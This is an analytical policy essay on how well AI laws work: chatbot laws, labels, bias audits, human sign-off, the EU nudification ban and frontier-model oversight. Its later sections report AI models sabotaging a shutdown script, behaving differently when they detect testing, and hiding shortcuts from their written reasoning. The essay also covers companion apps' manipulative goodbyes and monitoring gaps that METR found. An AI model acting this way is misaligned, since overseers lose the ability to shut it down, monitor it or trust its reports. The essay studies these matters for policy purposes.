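Industry pressure is the main alternative explanation to the theory that public pressure makes laws ineffective. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, allows a comparison of the two explanations because legislators changed it substantially between its first and final texts. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025. Its supporters included Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot.

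| Provision | First version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | For all users, repeated every three hours | For anyone who might think it human; repeated every three hours for known minors |
| Procedure for users who mention suicide | Yes | Yes, and operators must publish it |
| Ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use | Yes | No |
| Regular audits by outsiders | Yes | No |
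| Reports on how often the chatbot itself raised suicide | Yes | No |
| Users' right to sue | Yes | Yes |

Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill's breadth. After the late amendments, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them. He argued that it might end up banning minors from using such products altogether.

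The changes fit the lobbying explanation fairly well. The bill lost the audits and the rule about rewards, which would have cost companies money or changed how they designed their products, and which parents were least likely to notice. It kept the notice and the suicide procedure, which supporters could describe in a sentence. Public pressure seems to have protected the visible parts of the bill while organised interests weakened the rest, much as Edelman would have expected.

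This reading has two problems. The right to sue stayed in, although businesses usually fight hard against one. And even a legislator with no sympathy for the industry might have cut the ban on "encouraging" more use, because it is vague enough to cover almost any good product.

After the weak first law, Padilla returned in 2026 with SB 1119, and a matching bill, AB 2023, began in the Assembly. According to Steptoe, both would require age checks, a yearly risk assessment and independent audits, with the results going to the state's attorney general. Each passed its first chamber in May. Legislators were reconsidering the audits within a year of dropping them, much faster than the ten years California took to correct its bag law.

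The second bill is still a draft. Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

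The bill covers measures that both experts and the public favour, but its details determine how much they would achieve. An audit could make headlines even if the evaluator was unlicensed. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, they might seldom be able to act in time. The clause on state laws was further from public opinion, as only 16% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI.

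Anthropic may have had better reasons than self-interest. A court can protect a company from an arbitrary official, and a single national rule is cheaper to follow than dozens of state ones. Laufer and colleagues' model also gives a reason a developer might sincerely want binding rules. But voters are suspicious of such proposals. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the AI industry's proposed rules were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

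After the leak, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

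## Tests of AI labels, chatbot notices, bias audits and human sign-off

Legislators have required notices and labels far more often than audits, which matters more because notices and labels do not work well. Researchers and auditors have tested four common kinds of AI rule: labels on AI-made content, notices that a chatbot is a machine, bias audits of hiring software, and requirements that a person approve an automated decision. Some of these tests measure only whether companies complied, which is little evidence of whether the rules make anyone safer.

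### Labels and other provenance marks

Legislators who require provenance marks want to stop people from mistaking fabricated images, video or sound for real recordings. They usually ask for both a visible label and a hidden mark, such as data attached to the file, that a platform's software can use to recognise and label AI-made content.

| Place | Duties of AI companies and users | Duties of platforms | Start |
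|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Hidden marks on AI output; visible disclosure of deepfakes | Large platforms must reduce risks from deceptive fakes, with labels as one recognised method | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from older systems |
| China | Visible labels and hidden data | Check uploads for hidden data and label what they find | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool, for providers with over a million monthly users | Read hidden marks and show users what they indicate | Providers 2 August 2026; platforms 1 January 2027 |

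The EU's rules took effect in August (European Commission (2026), *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Older systems had four more months, until 2 December, and companies that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so many of those who post deepfakes have no legal duty to disclose them, and disclosure depends heavily on the platforms.

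Labels change what people believe, but only slightly. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans the same 24 simulated social media posts. Half the posts had AI-made images. Half of those posts, and half of the others, contained a false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-made image, and one saw labels with mistakes in a third of the posts.

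Labels on AI-made images reduced the share of people who believed false claims shown with those images from 17.9% to 15.1%. But people who saw labels also became less willing to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely significant. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

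This matters for fakes that the labels miss. People who saw labels with mistakes were worse at spotting false claims with AI-made images than people who saw perfect labels, and labelling on real platforms is much closer to the version with mistakes. The drop in belief in true claims probably matters less for now, since few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, and the researchers had to write most of the captions for the true claims themselves.

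Experiments with text had similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made British adults think an article less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites earlier research in which labels stating only that AI made something had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels warning that a post might mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The laws mostly require labels about origin, which are easier to apply because software can add them automatically, while somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading.

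Platforms also leave a lot of AI content unlabelled. In 2025, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's top search results and on 23% of Instagram's, although the Instagram figure is based on 13 posts. That autumn Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded 516 AI-made posts to five platforms, which labelled 169 (33%) of them. In Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), labelling rates ranged from 14% on Instagram (15 of 105 posts) to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest.

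The most thorough audit is *Drowning in AI Slop* by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026). In September they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried a standard hidden mark. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 resulting posts (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, far more than in the March audit, though that audit used different tools.

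The researchers also searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the posts by hand. By their reading of EU law, 43 were deepfakes, and the platforms had labelled 14 of these (33%). With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20% to 47%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted only those with clear signs of AI.

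Ordinary editing and reposting often remove hidden marks, and the platforms are partly responsible. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone. Users have little reason to declare AI-generated content themselves. Labelled posts can attract less engagement, and according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), few platforms do more than add a label when they catch undeclared content.

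The experiment and the audit together give a rough estimate of the effect of labelling. If a label lowers belief in a false claim by 2.8 percentage points and a third of deepfakes have one, labelling lowers belief by about 0.9 points on average. The median deepfake in the audit had 160,000 views. If each view came from a different person, about 1,400 fewer people would believe it. The estimate leaves out the extra trust that people place in unlabelled posts, which could cancel some or all of the gain.

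The best defence of labels is that the gaps are fixable, and labelling can work very well when companies cooperate. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* points out that in the March audit LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything Indicator had made with OpenAI's models. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, helped to design one of the marks. But in September YouTube missed an OpenAI video. People also want to know what they are looking at, whatever effect labels have on their beliefs. About 76% of those who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment wanted them on real platforms.

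### Chatbot notices and timed reminders

State laws on companion chatbots grew out of concern about emotional dependence and suicide. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law has required reminders every three hours for known minors since January 2026. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires a notice before the first use, after a week without use and whenever the user asks.

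A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would see the opening notice but never the three-hour reminder.

Researchers have hardly tested timed chatbot reminders. The closest field evidence may come from gambling. In 2014 Michael Auer and colleagues studied an online casino that had begun to show a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Before the change, 5 of the 11,232 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there, compared with 45 of 11,878 afterwards. The message made people about eight times as likely to stop, but more than 99% kept playing. Chatbot users differ from gamblers, but both may find it hard to stop.

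There is more research on how people feel when they know a machine is talking to them. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt more heard by messages from AI than by messages from other people, but that labeling the messages as AI reduced the effect. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same kind of AI-written reply as more empathic when they thought a person had sent it. A notice can therefore make a chatbot less comforting, which might protect someone from becoming attached or leave a distressed person feeling more alone.

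Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not seem to prevent attachment. In a four-week trial with 981 people, published in 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, everyone knew they were using ChatGPT. Those who used it most still reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that mandatory reminders could do harm. Most people who use companion chatbots already know that the chatbot isn't human, and some confide in it for that reason. Reminding an isolated person that their closest confidant isn't real could deepen their distress. The argument draws on related research, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

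Defenders can fairly reply that some users do lose track of the fact that they are talking to a machine, especially children and people with delusions, and that a notice costs almost nothing. A reminder also interrupts a long session, which has some value because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But that is a reason for a break, and for one much sooner than three hours.

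The same laws contain duties that address the harm more directly. New York and California both require a procedure for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. This duty could reach many people, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

A regulator can test a chatbot's crisis procedure by sending the chatbot realistic messages and having clinicians grade the replies. In a similar test in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions fairly consistently but varied on those in between.

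From July 2027, California's law will require operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This is a weak measure, because a high number could mean that the procedure works well, that many users are in distress or that the software refers people too readily. Legislators dropped from the bill a more informative measure of the product, which was how often the chatbot itself raised suicide.

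Legislators also dropped the ban on encouraging more use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message, and that such messages could greatly increase how long people stayed. A rule against such messages would change what happens when a user tries to leave. An inspector could check compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot many times, though few voters would notice the change.

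### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or ranks job applicants, to address discrimination that applicants cannot see. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days in advance (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021).

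The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

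*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined whether employers were obeying New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools. In the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered every public audit report they could find, 44 in total, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public report, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use hiring software.

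These figures do not show that 95% or more of employers broke the law. Some do not hire in New York City. Others may have decided that the law does not cover them, because it applies only where the software replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by having a recruiter make the final choice. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance".

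New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has done little to check whether employers follow the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The department relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used. The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, also makes this point about employers that disclose nothing.

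The city has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). No published study shows whether more employers now comply. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses of it (Cunningham and Witt 2026). The ban covers the harm itself, but an applicant still has to discover and prove the discrimination.

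Supporters of Local Law 144 can say that it was among the first laws of its kind, that the 116 public audits probably would not have been published without it, and that its worst faults are in its definitions and enforcement, which the city could change. Some employers may also have quietly dropped bad software to avoid publishing its results, a success that neither study could have detected. But nobody has compared the hiring of women or minorities before and after the law, so its effect on discrimination is unknown.

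### Human sign-off on automated decisions

Many laws require a person to take part when a computer makes an important decision. The General Data Protection Regulation gives Europeans a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, so that a person can understand, supervise and override them. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or other licensed professional may deny insurance cover on the grounds that treatment is not medically necessary.

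Legislators require human sign-off so that someone will catch wrong or unfair decisions and answer for them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that this usually fails. He surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not do the job the policies gave them, since they often deferred to the software when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right. He also found that the policies made it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, because having a person involved made it seem safe. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

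Human sign-off can involve little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the software was simple sorting technology that sped up payments.

Newer experiments mostly support Green's first point:

- Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases, along with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had been through 20 hours of training in AI. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the rest, even though they were free to ignore the advice.
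- Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from AI that favoured one racial group. Without biased advice, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. With strongly biased advice, they followed it up to 90% of the time.
- Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. When the researchers required people to correct the errors they flagged, which made flagging more work, people let more errors through. Those who distrusted AI caught more.
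- Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was secretly right or wrong. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Payment and feedback in a later experiment did not remove the effect.

Given the result on extra work, a rule that makes reviewers document every disagreement gives inspectors a better record but may also make it easier for reviewers to agree. Wilson and colleagues' result is a problem for Local Law 144 because a recruiter who makes the final choice can take software outside the law while reproducing the software's bias.

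These experiments used invented cases or simple tasks, and participants did not have to answer for real mistakes. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) reported results more favourable to human judgement from a trial of real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but the judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Keeping people in charge can prevent errors when they know things that the software does not.

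Defenders can add that a human signer gives the applicant or patient somebody to appeal to. This helps even if the signer catches few errors, provided that appeals get a proper second look. To get the kind of test Green wants, the law could also require that known errors be mixed into reviewers' work and that the share they catch be published.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It followed an outcry early that year over sexualised images of real women that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

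The EU ban on AI "nudification" apps is visible, like a bag ban, but it targets the tool that does the damage, while labels and notices only inform people. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

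The regulation that created this ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, by as much as 16 months (ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026)). The ban did not cause the delay, although combining a visible ban with a delay to less visible rules looks like drift. The Commission had proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, before the outcry, so the ban at most made the package easier to vote for.

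Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. They tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist, and none refused it because of its content. The sites' main safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent, which is compliance on paper, much like a cookie banner that gives visitors no real choice.

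Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban by that day, according to its Green party (Grüne (2026)). "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026)). One site under Estonian law did appear to have shut down. A first-day test can show very little about a law whose investigations have barely started, but it provides a baseline.

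The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and about 32 million from elsewhere. If EU visits fell to 2 million by next autumn while the rest stayed level, that would suggest a cut of about two thirds. Researchers would need to update the list of sites each month, because new ones will replace those that close. They would also need to allow for people who disguise their location or switch to running general-purpose AI models on their own computers. Otherwise the count could mislead, as Australia's count of removed accounts did.

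Fewer visits would still be only a step towards fewer victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. Most links led to pages that paired a politician's name with a nudification tool, or to remaining search results. Sites were actively hosting manipulated images of eight members. Repeating the search would show whether that number falls, but it would not cover the schoolgirls and private individuals whom these tools also harm.

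Regular anonymous surveys would provide better evidence. They could ask teenagers and young women, in the EU and in similar countries without a ban, whether anyone had made such an image of them in the past year. Police reports and takedowns would be less reliable, since both might rise because victims had heard about the law. If the surveys showed a clear drop in the EU and none elsewhere, the evidence that the ban worked would be stronger than the current evidence for any of the other four measures.

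| Measure | Visibility to voters | Ease of paper compliance | Measured effect | Gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labels | High | Moderate; a platform can label some posts and miss most deepfakes | About 3 points less belief in false claims with labelled AI images; slightly worse judgement overall | Real sharing; effects after years of exposure |
| Chatbot notices | High | Very easy; a line of text is enough | No direct test of timed reminders; labels make AI replies less comforting | Distressed users, children, shorter intervals |
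| Bias audits | Low | Easy; an employer can publish a poor result or decide that the law does not apply | 18 reports from 391 employers; effect on hiring unknown | Who uses the software; hiring before and after the law |
| Human sign-off | Moderate | Very easy; a signature takes seconds | People often follow wrong advice, though a judge did better than an algorithm alone | Real decisions; trained reviewers whom someone tests regularly |
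| Nudification ban | High | Easy if authorities accept a consent box, hard if they test the tools | Nine of ten leading sites accessible on the first day | Visits over time, substitutes and surveys of victims |

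## Reviews of the rules for the most powerful AI models

Unlike labels and chatbot notices, which deal with harm to one person at a time, laws on frontier models deal with rarer and much larger harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They bind only the few companies that train such models. Voters will hardly ever see these laws at work, so the main danger is that companies will comply only on paper, not that politicians will pass laws for show.

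### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both put their main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The Act describes those duties only broadly, so a voluntary EU code of practice spells out how companies can meet them.

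*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares these three sets of rules with six others, including a proposal from Anthropic. It finds four duties in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it (often with commercial secrets removed), assess each model's risks and act to reduce them. It attributes the similarity to the same companies, academics and campaigners having advised on all nine.

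The rules differ more in what they count as a serious risk. The American laws cover catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

| Duty | California | New York | EU code | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, and follow it | Yes | Yes, with a report on each model to the AI Office | That the document exists and, with more work, whether the company followed it |
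| Test models for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | That a test took place, but seldom whether it would have revealed a danger |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether a report came late, but only for incidents it hears about |
| Accept outside inspection | Optional, but the company must say whether it did | Optional, but the company must say whether it did | Required, with exceptions | The inspectors' findings, if they had enough access |

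Testing gives the strongest evidence of safety but is the hardest duty to check, while publishing is the easiest to check and gives the weakest evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues that the science of auditing and verification lags behind the talk about it. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to disprove.

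Outside inspection could close part of the gap, but American legislators found this duty the hardest to keep. New York's bill originally required it. California's senators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. According to CSIS, New York's version met fierce opposition, and both states' experience showed how fragile such a duty is when industry objects. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which the state approved in 2026. The EU code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework."

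Experts and voters both strongly favour outside audits, so the requirement is more likely to have disappeared because of lobbying than because either group opposed it. California's chatbot law, which also lost its audit requirement, followed a similar pattern.

Employees can tell a regulator things that company filings leave out. California protects people who report dangers inside a company. New York's legislators dropped similar protections from the RAISE Act, although CSIS describes them as cheap and effective.

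### How much companies promise

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how strict to be, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 leaves the company a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines it using affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object lets people do. In this method's terms, a locked door refuses entry, while a "staff only" sign discourages it. The paper grades OpenAI's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse some action by the chief executive, the company's safety advisory group or the board's safety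 committee. It also compares the framework's coverage with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

The researchers found that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation of three of the 24 kinds of AI risk and some research on three more, and leaves the other 18 to the company's discretion. The chief executive appoints the members of the safety advisory group, sets the budget for the work, and may reject the group's advice or act without it. The board's committee can reverse those decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system, provided that it says so publicly, stays stricter than the rival and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. The researchers conclude that the framework does not guarantee any reduction in risk.

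Part of that conclusion follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", so neither it nor any other voluntary policy could demand anything in their sense. Their list of risks includes environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which is a strange standard for a document about mass casualties. They also cite a May 2024 announcement to state that the chief executive co-led the board's safety committee, but OpenAI had removed him from it that September. Reading the text also cannot show what the company does. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for many risks outside the framework, as the researchers acknowledge.

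The more serious finding is that the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers, and a law like SB 53 does not fix this. If the company's framework permits the executive to overrule them, doing so complies with the framework, and enforcers only check that the company did what its own rules allow.

Outside groups rated the frameworks poorly before the law took effect. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. Another rater, SaferAI, gave the top scorer 34% for risk management. Both groups want stricter rules, so their standards are probably demanding.

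Companies sometimes hold back models voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. That was consistent with a promise leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But no official could have ordered Anthropic to do it. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but the legislature removed that clause.

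### What inspectors found at Anthropic

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. The company reasoned that its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low, that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

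METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk had been low as of July, but their main reason was different. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of models to behave well.

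Why the risk is low matters for the next model. If training and safeguards keep it low, a more capable model trained and guarded in the same way may be safe too. But if current models are too weak to do much harm, their low risk is no reassurance about stronger ones. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

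They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the published report would have reached the right conclusion about the level of risk, but would have overestimated the monitoring and had no independent opinion on which of the company's reasons to believe.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their inspection only on Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and wrote it under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a company facing worse findings might have removed some of them.

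METR later got much more access for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This finding is more useful to a regulator than a general verdict on risk, because crossing a threshold is supposed to prompt more precautions.

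However, readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A government inspector could solve this problem more easily than a voluntary one, because officials bound by confidentiality could read what the public cannot, as bank supervisors do.

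Inspection can also improve what a company publishes. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. After further exchanges, METR (2026) wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the two had discussed.

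Publishing risk reports also has defenders, and Anthropic's August report supplies some of their best evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of the company, goes through admissions that Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the company had trained a model on examples of misaligned behaviour during a production run. Inspectors can use such a report to decide where to look instead of guessing.

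All of this inspection happened because Anthropic agreed to it. Short and Toffel found that American factories with poor records were the least likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. A developer with a poor record is also unlikely to invite METR to inspect it.

### Scores that rise by themselves

A regulator short of inspectors might prefer a number, such as a model's score on a standard safety test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined what such scores measure. They combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then calculated how closely scores on each safety test correlated with the capability scores.

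Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked a model's general capability, so a company could build a bigger model, do no safety work and still report an improvement. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety test and its old one scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 79, then nine of the ten points came with the extra capability and only one can be credited to the company's safety work. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models did worse.

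A gain on a safety test can be real even if scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes because it is more capable may give safer medical advice. The problem arises when a company presents the gain as evidence that its safety work is keeping up, or when a law accepts the score as proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) draw on this result in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue that simple, standardised tests are often poor guides to a system's effects in the world.

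The problem has since become harder. Cotra writes that it is difficult to tell whether training has made models better behaved or has taught them to do well on tests of behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently during the test, and Anthropic says in its report's limitations that this may be more common than the company believes.

Reading a model's written reasoning offers a partial check, but developers can make it less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it described openly in its reasoning. Openly described shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

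A regulator that rewarded clean-looking reasoning could produce the same result across an industry while its own figures showed progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of work predicts this when an employer pays for the easily measured part of a job.

### Shutdown powers

An off switch is an AI safety measure that is easy to picture, and it polls well. In September 2026 Senator Kennedy brought his shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, to the Senate. That week, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections.

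Kennedy tried to get around this by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and the Senate blocked the bill (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, citing the risks of the bill and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026)). His objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

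If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can already cut off users or turn off the machines. Requiring an off switch adds something if it makes the company plan and rehearse a shutdown, because stopping a model that hospitals or banks rely on could itself do harm. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download, the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

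A model also may not always cooperate with a shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs where it had been told to allow the shutdown. A switch outside the model's reach, such as one that cuts the power, avoids this problem, but someone still has to notice in time that it should be used.

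The harder questions are who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. A bipartisan House bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu would address the first by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Officials would still need to know what was happening inside the company, so the power would be much more useful with inspections and incident reports.

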